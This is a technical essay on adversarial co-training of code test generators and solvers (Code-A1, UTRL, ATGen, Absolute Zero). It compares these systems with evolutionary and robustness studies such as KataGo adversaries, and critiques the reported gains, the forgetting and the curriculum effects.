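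This result was impressive, but it comes from comparing the best networks, and the paper doesn't say how many runs each was chosen from. All the networks also started with 32 comparisons copied from known designs. Hillis also tried changing the tests over time without evolving them but gives no results for that version, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from tests that adapted to the networks.

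A 16-position sorting network can be tested exhaustively, whereas most programming problems have far too many possible inputs. There are only 65,536 sequences of 16 zeros and ones, and a network that sorts all of them will sort any sequence. If the parasites stop finding failures, testing the network on all 65,536 shows whether it is correct. Without that check, a nearly correct network would be hard to tell from a correct one. If it failed on just one of those sequences, 20 random tests would have a 0.03% chance of including it.

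### Disengagement, and a reward for losing sometimes

Evolving the tests can also create a new problem, because one population may become too strong for the other. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) demonstrated this with a deliberately simple setup. Two populations of 25 strings, each with 100 binary digits, started as all zeros. In each contest, the string with more ones won. One population, the parasites, had an advantage because their mutated digits became ones 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the other population, the hosts.

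In a typical run, the parasites twice got so far ahead that every parasite beat every host, once for about 25 generations and once for about 250. During these periods, all members of a population had the same score, so selection could not favor any of them. Random mutation made both populations worse, and they drifted back towards 75 ones for the parasites and 50 for the hosts. They recovered only when a lucky mutation closed the gap.

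A disengaged test generator should keep its skills better than these strings did, because GRPO barely changes the model when every test set in a group earns the same reward. However, the validity rewards in UTRL and Code-A1 still train the generator to write safe tests when none of its tests exposes a failure, which would make it even less likely to find the solver's remaining flaws.

Cartlidge and Bullock proposed rewarding parasites most when they win often but not always. Let *x* be the number of opponents a parasite defeats divided by the number that the best current parasite defeats. Its fitness is

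*f* = 2*x*/λ − *x*²/λ²

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *x* equals λ. Applied to a test generator whose best test set defeats all eight programs, the formula gives:

| Programs defeated | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ at 0.75, a test set that defeats six programs scores higher than one that defeats all eight. The difference is small, but it can affect training as much as a large one because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Small differences also mattered as much as large ones for the strings, which reproduced through tournaments where only the order of the scores counted.

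In the contest between strings, setting λ to 0.75 kept the two populations engaged for a whole run, and both ended up with more ones than either would have reached alone. When λ was too low, both stayed at a mediocre level. Larger populations and more opponents per string also made disengagement less common. An earlier paper, *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), applied the idea to sorting networks, and its results suggested that the idea could help on practical problems.

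The formula can prevent disengagement but can't end it. If every program fails all eight test sets in a group, each set gets 0.89 and the solver and generator are stuck again. The formula also helps only when the generator is too strong, and a stalled generator is usually too weak. When the generator finds no failures, the best score is zero and *x* is undefined. Applying the same idea to the solver would mean rewarding it for failing some tests, which makes little sense when the aim is correct programs.

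Cartlidge and Bullock also built a game that tends to produce cycling, in which hosts won by matching the parasites' digits and parasites won by avoiding a match. With ordinary rewards, the hosts gained ones, the parasites responded with more zeros, the hosts followed them, and so on. One standard remedy is resource sharing, which splits the credit for beating an opponent among everyone who beat it, so that unusual winners get more credit. Resource sharing kept the populations varied, but made them prone to settling into several mediocre strategies that kept each other from changing. A novelty bonus for test generators could plausibly have the same effect, producing varied tests that the solver no longer learns from.

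### How the Mistake Book handles forgetting

Cycling happens only if the solver forgets, so the obvious defence is to replay past failures by testing the solver on them again. Code-A1 does this with its Mistake Book.

Wang and colleagues keep a separate list of tests for every programming problem, with a count for each test. Suppose the generator writes [7, 7, 4] for one of the faulty sorting programs and the program fails. The system adds the test to the list with a count of one. When the same problem comes up again, the system retrieves the stored tests with the highest counts and runs all eight new programs on them. A test's count goes up by one for each program that fails it and down by one for each program that passes. If five programs fail [7, 7, 4] and three pass, its count goes from one to three. The system removes a test from the list when its count reaches zero.

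This rule keeps the tests that the solver still fails, but it doesn't fully prevent forgetting. Each problem comes up only about three times in training. If the solver fails a test the first time and passes it the second, that test can leave the book before the third. If the solver has forgotten the fix by then, nothing in the book will reveal it. Keeping a sample of passed tests would fix this but would add some running time.

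Replay also preserves bad tests. If the reference solution has a bug, correct programs will keep failing the affected test, and its count will keep rising. One sample entry in the paper, with a count of ten, expects `can_rearrange_to_palindrome` to return False for the string "aaa" and the number 1. Going by the function's name, this looks wrong, since "aaa" is already a palindrome, although the number may change the task. A test that keeps failing like this is worth checking by hand.

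When Wang and colleagues trained their smallest system without the Mistake Book, the solver's scores changed as follows:

| Benchmark | With the Mistake Book | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 72.69% | 69.66% |
| MBPP+ | 63.33% | 63.94% |
| BigCodeBench | 34.82% | 33.73% |
| Average | 56.95% | 55.78% |

They conclude that the book mainly prevents catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones. The drop on HumanEval+ is consistent with this, but it is about five problems out of 164, and the MBPP+ score rose slightly. The book could also help by making rewards easier to compare, since all eight programs run on the same stored tests, and by giving extra weight to tests that have proved difficult. Measuring forgetting directly would mean saving every test that the solver passes, rerunning them all at the end of training, and counting the new failures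 with and without the book.

Wang and colleagues also plotted how many tests entered and left the book at each step. The number leaving rose sharply once replay began, and the two curves later converged. The paper describes this as an equilibrium in which the generator finds ever subtler bugs and the solver repairs them. But the curves would look the same if the same tests kept leaving the book and coming back. To distinguish the two explanations, one would only need to keep a record of deleted tests and count how many new entries had been in the book before.

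The evidence of forgetting is clearer in image recognition. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector over five rounds to cope with printed patterns that made it overlook people. In each round, they made new patterns against the latest detector. They compared training on only the newest patterns with training on all the patterns so far, and measured progress with patterns from each round that the detector had never trained on.

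With three new patterns per round and no replay, each detector handled the latest kind of pattern fairly well, but its successor did worse on that kind. Replay eliminated this loss. New patterns still lowered the accuracy of detectors trained with replay, and hardening restored only part of the lost accuracy. Bayer and colleagues couldn't say whether more rounds would have settled the contest, partly because each pattern took about three and a half hours to make.

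### Contests that ran for many rounds

Two longer contests are better evidence of whether a solver eventually runs out of blind spots. In both, the solver retained what it had learned earlier but still lost to new attacks.

In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to create images of handwritten digits that a classifier would misread, making them from scratch rather than slightly altering existing ones. After each round, they added 80,000 of the images to the classifier's training data and trained the classifier until it got almost all of them right. They then reset the generator to its original state and trained it against the improved classifier.

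In each of the first few rounds, the share of images that fooled the classifier climbed to over 80%. After 30 rounds and about 2.4 million stored images, the result was much the same. An older method, whose generator did not adapt to the classifier, soon stopped fooling it. If Dunn and colleagues had used only that method, they might have concluded that the classifier had become robust.

Some of these failures may be labelling errors, because an image meant to be a 4 might look more like a 9. In an earlier experiment with a different classifier, human judges agreed with the intended digit for 80% of the images that fooled it. If that rate held here, where 80% of images fooled the classifier, about 64% of all the images would still be genuine mistakes by the classifier. But nobody checked the labels again after 30 rounds, and they could have become less accurate.

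In the board game Go, the rules decide who has won, so labels aren't an issue. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human but has a weakness that even amateurs can learn to avoid. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until it could beat the current adversary, then the adversary trained until it could beat the new KataGo or used up its computing budget.

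The final KataGo beat all of the earlier adversaries, so it had not forgotten its lessons. It still had blind spots:

| Opponent | Search KataGo used per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 steps | 42% |
| New adversary, started from an early checkpoint | 512 steps | 81% |
| The same new adversary | 4,096 steps | 4% |

At 512 search steps KataGo is well above human level. The new adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo. Most of the reliable attacks exploited versions of the same weakness, which suggests that KataGo had learned to handle each version it met without learning what they had in common. A code solver could likewise learn to pass tests that resemble [7, 7, 4] without learning to remove duplicates in general.

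The middle of this contest most closely resembles a stalled test generator. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, but the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the weaker adversaries had got stuck during training and that the KataGo versions they faced were no more robust than the last one. Anyone who had stopped after round eight could have wrongly decided that KataGo was secure.

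An earlier defence had failed in a similar way. KataGo's developers had trained it on positions that exploited the weakness, and the original adversary's win rate fell to zero. After further training, a version of that adversary won 92% of its games, using 8% as much computing power as the defence.

These results don't transfer directly to code. A Go program has to respond well to an opponent that can steer the game, whereas a program that finds the second-largest number can be correct on every input. Solutions to a short programming exercise may have only a few plausible flaws, and a solver could learn to avoid them all. But UTRL's solver was nowhere near that point, because about 85% of its programs were wrong.

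### Which remedies seem to help

Replay requires few resources and the detector experiment supports it, but it only protects against failures already found. Dunn and colleagues kept every old image, and KataGo's training data included games from all earlier rounds, but neither prevented new failures.

Training against several opponents at once also has some support. In Bayer and colleagues' experiments, detectors trained against three new patterns per round generally did better than those trained against one. For code, the easiest way to build a group of opponents is to save copies of a single generator, but these may share the same gaps. KataGo's nine adversaries were successive versions of one model, and beating the first eight did not protect it from the ninth. Separately trained generators from different model families would probably be more useful. Tseng and colleagues suggested methods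 that maintain a population of strategies, but did not test any.

Lee and colleagues think that a larger generator would keep UTRL improving for more rounds. This is plausible because a stronger model should be able to find subtler bugs, but their results provide little evidence for or against it. They trained a 14-billion-parameter generator for one round of 100 steps. Using its tests to choose among Qwen3-8B's attempts yielded a correct program on 15.0% of problems, compared with 14.9% for the 4-billion-parameter generator after two rounds. The smaller model had trained for longer and against a stronger opponent, so a fair comparison would also give the larger one a second and third round.

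The existing generator might also need more training. In the Go contest, attacking took 18 times as much computing power as defending. UTRL trained its generator for 220 steps over the first two rounds and its solver for 330. A step doesn't take the same computing power for both models, but if finding a flaw in code is also much harder than fixing it, the generator should have received more training than the solver.

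Restarting the generator is probably the most informative remedy, because it also helps to diagnose the stall. Researchers could freeze the final solver, take a copy of the generator from before adversarial training, and train it against that solver alone. In Code-A1, the copy that had learned the test format by imitation would be a natural starting point. If the new generator found failures that the old one had missed, the old one must have been stuck. If it found none, that would be some evidence that the solver had improved, but both generators might lack the same ability.

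Restarts don't always work. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the final KataGo, starting from the original adversary instead of the early checkpoint, and it also failed when KataGo searched more deeply. The ninth adversary, whose training had continued through all the previous rounds, did much better against deeper search. So it seems sensible to keep training the old generator alongside a new one and count the failures that either finds.

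## Whether the solver benefits from the changing tests

A generator that keeps finding new failures is worth training only if the solver ends up better than it would with a good fixed set of tests. Most published comparisons can't show whether it does, because adversarial training changes several things about the tests at once.

### Better tests, more tests, or a better order

Suppose one solver practises the second-largest-number problem with [1, 2, 3] as its only test, while a copy of it trains against an adversarial generator and ends up writing better programs. The generator may have written better tests, such as [7, 7, 4], which would have been just as useful in a fixed set. It may have written more tests, which would help because forty ordinary lists are more likely than one to include duplicates. Or the tests may have arrived in a useful order, with [7, 7, 4] first and [−5, −2, −9]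 only after the solver had switched to programs that scan the list.

Only the benefit from the order of the tests is a curriculum effect. If better tests or more tests explain the gain, researchers could train a generator once, save its tests and reuse them for every later solver.

The order of the tests may matter less than it seems, because a test that every program passes doesn't change the advantages under GRPO. In the first example, two of the eight programs remove duplicates and six don't. If a fixed set contains both [7, 7, 4] and [−5, −2, −9], all eight pass the test with negative numbers, so the two correct programs get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.5. The advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, exactly as they would be with [7, 7, 4] alone. If the solver later switches to scanning programs, the same fixed set starts to penalise their flaw without any reordering.

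This depends on rewarding the share of tests passed. If a program earns a reward only by passing every test, a single test that all eight programs fail reduces every reward to zero, even if the programs differ on the other tests. Hard tests introduced too early could then harm the solver's training.

### Replaying one run's tests

A direct experiment would run adversarial training once and save every test, along with its problem and the step at which it appeared. New copies of the original solver would then train on the saved tests in different ways:

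| Version | Tests for a given problem |
|---|---|
| Live | New tests, written during this solver's own training |
| Replayed | The saved tests, in their original order |
| Shuffled | The saved tests, in random order |
| Reversed | The saved tests, latest first |
| Fixed set | All the saved tests, every time the problem comes up |

The gap between the replayed and shuffled versions measures the effect of order. If going from easy to hard helps, the reversed version should do worst. If the live version does better than the replayed one, that would mean the solver benefits from tests written in response to its own programs. Comparing the fixed set with the shuffled version measures the effect of the number of tests, because the fixed set runs more at each step. Training on an equal number of tests from the untrained generator would show how much the tests themselves improved.

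Code-A1 would leave little room for order within a problem, since each problem comes up only about three times.

Adversarial training needs to be compared with fixed or refreshed pools of the same size, as Liang and colleagues recommend, to separate the effect of the interaction from that of extra examples. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) used a similar design with human writers. Over 20 rounds, the writers had either no model to fool, a fixed model, or a model that the researchers updated after each round. The researchers collected 550 examples per round in each condition, before checking the labels. Nobody appears to have published the full set of replay comparisons for a test generator.

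### Code-A1's tests as a fixed set

The nearest published comparison comes from Wang and colleagues. They had several test generators write tests for the training problems, then trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter solver on each fixed set with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table also includes the solver from live co-training:

| Training tests | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench | Average |
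|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.42% | 60.87% | 29.34% | 51.21% |
| Fixed, from the untrained generator | 69.68% | 63.66% | 32.85% | 55.40% |
| Fixed, from the imitation-trained generator | 71.49% | 64.24% | 32.93% | 56.22% |
| Fixed, human tests | 71.15% | 63.30% | 34.23% | 56.23% |
| Fixed, from Code-A1's trained generator | 71.67% | 64.42% | 34.17% | 56.75% |
| Live co-training | 72.69% | 63.33% | 34.82% | 56.95% |

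Live training raised the solver's average score by 5.74 points. A fixed set of tests from the trained generator raised it by 5.54 points, and tests from the untrained generator raised it by 4.19. Live training's 0.2-point lead over the fixed set wasn't consistent across benchmarks, since the fixed set did about a point better on MBPP+.

Wang and colleagues report one score per version, without repeated training runs or error bars. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, which reduces the luck in sampling programs but doesn't show how much the result would change if they trained the solver again. That variation can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated the same training with different random seeds, which changed only some starting values and the order of the data. The scores varied between runs about twice as much as expected from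 the usual error bar.

In *What Broke & Why* (2026), where the standard deviation between runs is about 5 points, establishing a 2-point gain takes about 99 runs per version. The number of runs depends on the ratio of the gain to the standard deviation. Code-A1's averages are probably much steadier, but even with a standard deviation of half a point, a gap of 0.2 points would still take about 99 runs per version. At that standard deviation, with one run of each version, the 95% interval for the true difference would be about −1.2 to +1.6 points. Live training could be slightly worse than the fixed set, the same, or usefully better, though a very large advantage is unlikely.

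The same caution applies to the half-point lead of the generated tests over the ones Wang and colleagues call "human-annotated". Those tests come from KodCode, a synthetic dataset, so it's unclear how many of them people wrote.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of test order. The fixed set came from the finished generator, while the live solver trained at first on tests from a generator that had learned only the format. If these weaker early tests held the live solver back and a good order helped it, the two effects could have cancelled out.

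However, the live solver had the Mistake Book, and without it, live training averaged almost a point less than training on the fixed set. It did worse still when the generator couldn't see the solver's program. A fixed set may not need a Mistake Book, because its old tests are never removed.

With larger models, live training beat training on the human tests by 1.01 points at 3 billion parameters and by 0.35 at 7 billion. The fixed-set comparison covers only the smallest model, so better tests could also explain these leads.

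### ATGen and its supply of faulty programs

*ATGen* reverses the usual roles by training the test generator on faulty programs that get harder. Li and colleagues trained generators with 3 and 7 billion parameters to read a problem and a faulty program, then write one test. The generator earns reward for a correct expected output, for a correct test that the program fails, and for following the required format. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the faulty programs, 16,822 for training and 911 for evaluation.

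In the adversarial version, GPT-4o-mini also supplies replacement programs. It attempts the problem several more times without seeing the generator's test, and the system looks for an attempt that passes this test but fails the human-written ones. Li and colleagues preferred this to asking for deliberate bugs, which might be artificial. The unconditional mode seeks a replacement for every program, while the adaptive mode seeks one only when the original fails the generator's test.

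The paper describes an opponent that "continuously crafts harder bugs", but that opponent, GPT-4o-mini, is never trained and doesn't respond to the tests. Only the filter adapts, so the setup is closer to selecting from a fixed pool than to a contest between two learners.

In the results, the attack rate is the share of tests that both state the correct output and defeat the program:

| Training | Correct outputs, 3B | Attack rate, 3B | Correct outputs, 7B | Attack rate, 7B |
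|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.05% | 6.58% | 26.56% | 14.37% |
| Without the adversarial loop | 66.95% | 29.96% | 71.56% | 34.02% |
| Unconditional mode | 68.93% | 32.38% | 74.97% | 34.57% |
| Adaptive mode | 70.36% | 30.95% | 74.42% | 36.99% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed collection of bugs produced most of the improvement. For the 7B model it added almost 20 points to the attack rate, and the better adversarial mode added another 3, raising the count from 310 to 337 of the 911 programs. The standard error of that last gain is about 2 points, not counting variation between training runs. The better mode also differs between model sizes. Li and colleagues attribute this to what larger and smaller models need, but it could easily be chance. Still, all four adversarial results are above their baselines, so a small benefit is plausible.

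The gain is spread fairly evenly across easy, medium and hard bugs, but it should be concentrated on hard bugs if harder bugs were responsible for it. Li and colleagues split the evaluation programs into three equal groups by how often an untrained model defeated them. In adaptive mode, the 7B generator's attack rate rose by 3.3 points on the easy group, 3.0 on the medium group and 2.6 on the hard group.

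Much of the gain seems to come from the generator predicting outputs more accurately. Li and colleagues also measured how often the generator's inputs exposed the bug once they had corrected any wrong outputs. Across three training configurations, the adversarial loop changed this rate by +1.1, +1.5 and −1.2 points, while output accuracy rose by 2.5, 1.2 and 5.7 points. A system like Code-A1, which corrects outputs with a reference solution, would benefit less from better output prediction.

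The supply of harder programs also ran low. Li and colleagues varied how many attempts GPT-4o-mini could make at finding a program that evaded the current test:

| Maximum attempts | Share of evasive programs | Correct outputs | Inputs that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.1% | 74.09% | 47.96% |
| 20 | 23.0% | 72.99% | 49.50% |
| 30 | 23.7% | 70.69% | 49.94% |

If every attempt at every problem had the same chance of success, tripling the limit would have raised the share from 17.1% to about 43%. The adaptive mode can't reach 43%, because it leaves a program in place when the generator fails to defeat it. But the last ten attempts added less than one point, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini could produce few further evasive programs for most problems. A code model that learned from its failures might have produced more. Meanwhile, output accuracy fell by 3.4 points, to slightly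 below the 71.56% that the generator reached without an adversarial loop.

Li and colleagues trained a solver on ATGen's tests, and it did better than solvers trained on tests from an untrained model or from UTGen, an earlier system that learned from fixed examples. They didn't include the version of ATGen without the adversarial loop in the comparison, so this experiment can't show whether the loop helped the solver.

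### Training only the solver

Another way to look for a curriculum effect is to stop training the question writer. Zhao and colleagues did this with their coding-puzzle system, Absolute Zero. These are average scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Solver role only | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Both roles | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

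Training only the solver kept 5.6 of the 7 points gained. Zhao and colleagues concluded that training the puzzle writer helps but may not be the most critical part of the system. Showing the writer earlier puzzles and asking for something different mattered more, since the overall score fell to 43.8 without that step.

The 1.4-point gap is also hard to interpret. Two of the six mathematics benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and each extra correct answer on either adds almost 0.3 points to the overall score, so five more correct answers would close the gap.

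This experiment also leaves the puzzles free to change. It removes the reward for writing puzzles of suitable difficulty, but the same model writes and solves the puzzles, so training the solver also changes the puzzle writer.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) contains the closest thing to a replay experiment, using a much larger model with 32 billion parameters. The model introduces bugs into real software projects and repairs them. One version was trained only to repair valid, solvable bugs saved from earlier self-play runs. It did worse on 1,231 real software tasks than the version trained with live self-play, and the paper concludes that an evolving supply of bugs is essential.

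This is some of the better evidence for live training, but the live version also practised writing bugs. Writing a bug requires the model to find out which tests pass, break something meaningful and hide the damage, which may well teach it skills that help with repairs, as the paper itself points out. Training on bug writing alone made the model worse, but bug writing could still help when combined with repairs. A fairer comparison would have the replay version write bugs too, while taking its repair tasks from the saved collection.

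The same paper compared two rewards for bug writing, one that took account of how often the solver succeeded and one that only required a valid bug. The difference in results was negligible, so pressure to match the solver's level probably doesn't explain why live training worked better.

Other systems lost more when researchers froze the question writer. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports a drop of 3.2 points after freezing both the question writer and the solver that judges its questions. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a solver facing an untrained question writer soon earned about 90% of the possible reward, so it had little left to learn. An untrained writer's questions are worse as well as unchanging, so the right comparison would be with a large fixed set of questions from the trained writer, as in the Code-A1 experiment.

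### What random orderings did in image recognition

Teaching models easy material first is a much older idea than adversarial test generators, and its record is mixed. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when order matters. They scored each image by how consistently other models classified it correctly. They then began training with part of the collection and gradually added the rest, going from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or in random order. The random order is a good control because its training set also starts small and grows.

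With normal training times, the three orders performed about equally well, and none clearly beat ordinary training on the whole collection. Many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but Wu and colleagues had tried 180 schedules for each order, and the best of 180 attempts will look good by luck alone. So they also ran ordinary training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three and took the best group. Against this baseline, the advantage disappeared. Papers on test generators usually compare a tuned adversarial system with a single baseline run, so any advantage they report could also be due to luck.

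Order did help in two situations. When Wu and colleagues cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, starting with easy images gave better results, and the benefit grew as training got shorter. Starting with easy images also helped when they gave between 20% and 80% of the images random labels. With 20% or 60% wrong labels, however, the best schedules never reached the mislabelled images, so the benefit there came from leaving out bad data.

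Both situations have rough parallels in test generation. Code-A1 trains for only 111 steps, and R-Zero's labels are often wrong. But a solver trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always fails, whereas an image classifier can learn something from every labelled image. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model trained with GRPO only on hard tasks scored zero at every level of difficulty. A solver that starts that far behind clearly needs some easy tasks, although mixing them in at random might work as well as putting them first.

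Recent experiments disagree on whether ordering training problems by difficulty helps language models. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found that it had no consistent advantage over random sampling on synthetic reasoning tasks, either in reinforcement learning or in training on worked examples. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) found that order could make a substantial difference in mathematics, but whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy worked better depended on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty. A rise in the difficulty of the tests is therefore weak evidence that their order is helping the solver.

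Difficulty may also be the wrong thing to track. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that a solve rate doesn't show how much a solver would gain from practising a task. Instead, it compares the direction in which training on the task would change the model with the direction that would improve the model's answers to a set of reference problems. The more closely the two agree, the more a small training step on the task should help. Researchers could apply this measure to a generator's early and late tests, using solvers saved at both times. If the late tests would have helped the early solver just as much, they could have been used from the start.

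### Faults and models from outside the training run

A solver and a generator that train together can adapt to each other's tendencies, as UTRL's solver may have done. Both then seem to improve when they are measured only against each other.

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model both to put bugs into correct programs and to repair them. Both sides improved by the standards of a cross-play matrix, since the bugs became harder for a saved copy of the repairer, and the repairer got better at fixing bugs from a saved copy of the bug writer.

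They then tested the repairer on bugs from other sources. Their benchmark uses the same 127 programming tasks and varies only the source of the bugs. People wrote some of the bugs, other language models made some by accident, and a third group came from faulty programs that a model wrote and people then edited. The repairer improved on these bugs at first but got worse as training continued, most clearly on the ones people had written or edited. The tests could show only that a bug broke the program, not that anyone would make such a mistake.

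Choi and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding the bug writer for bugs that resembled a collection of 900 realistic ones, and by mixing that collection into the repairer's practice. The average repair rate was 7 percentage points higher than with ordinary self-play. The realistic bugs came from the same sources as the benchmark's, so some of that gain may come from practice on similar kinds of mistake. But the full system also beat a version that mixed in the same realistic bugs without training its bug writer, which suggests that training the bug writer alongside the repairer can help if the bugs stay realistic.

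ATGen needs a similar check because GPT-4o-mini wrote its training bugs, their harder replacements and the bugs in the final evaluation. A higher attack rate could mean that the generator learned which mistakes GPT-4o-mini tends to make, or that it got better at finding bugs in general. Evaluating it on programs written by people and by unrelated models would distinguish these explanations.

The solver's improvement also depends on its starting model. The Code-A1 and ATGen experiments both started from Qwen2.5 models, as did most of Absolute Zero's. When Zhao and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B instead, Absolute Zero raised the average score by 3.2 points, from 16.0 to 19.2, compared with about 10 points for a Qwen model of similar size. The same Llama model reached 20.5 after ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of mathematics problems.
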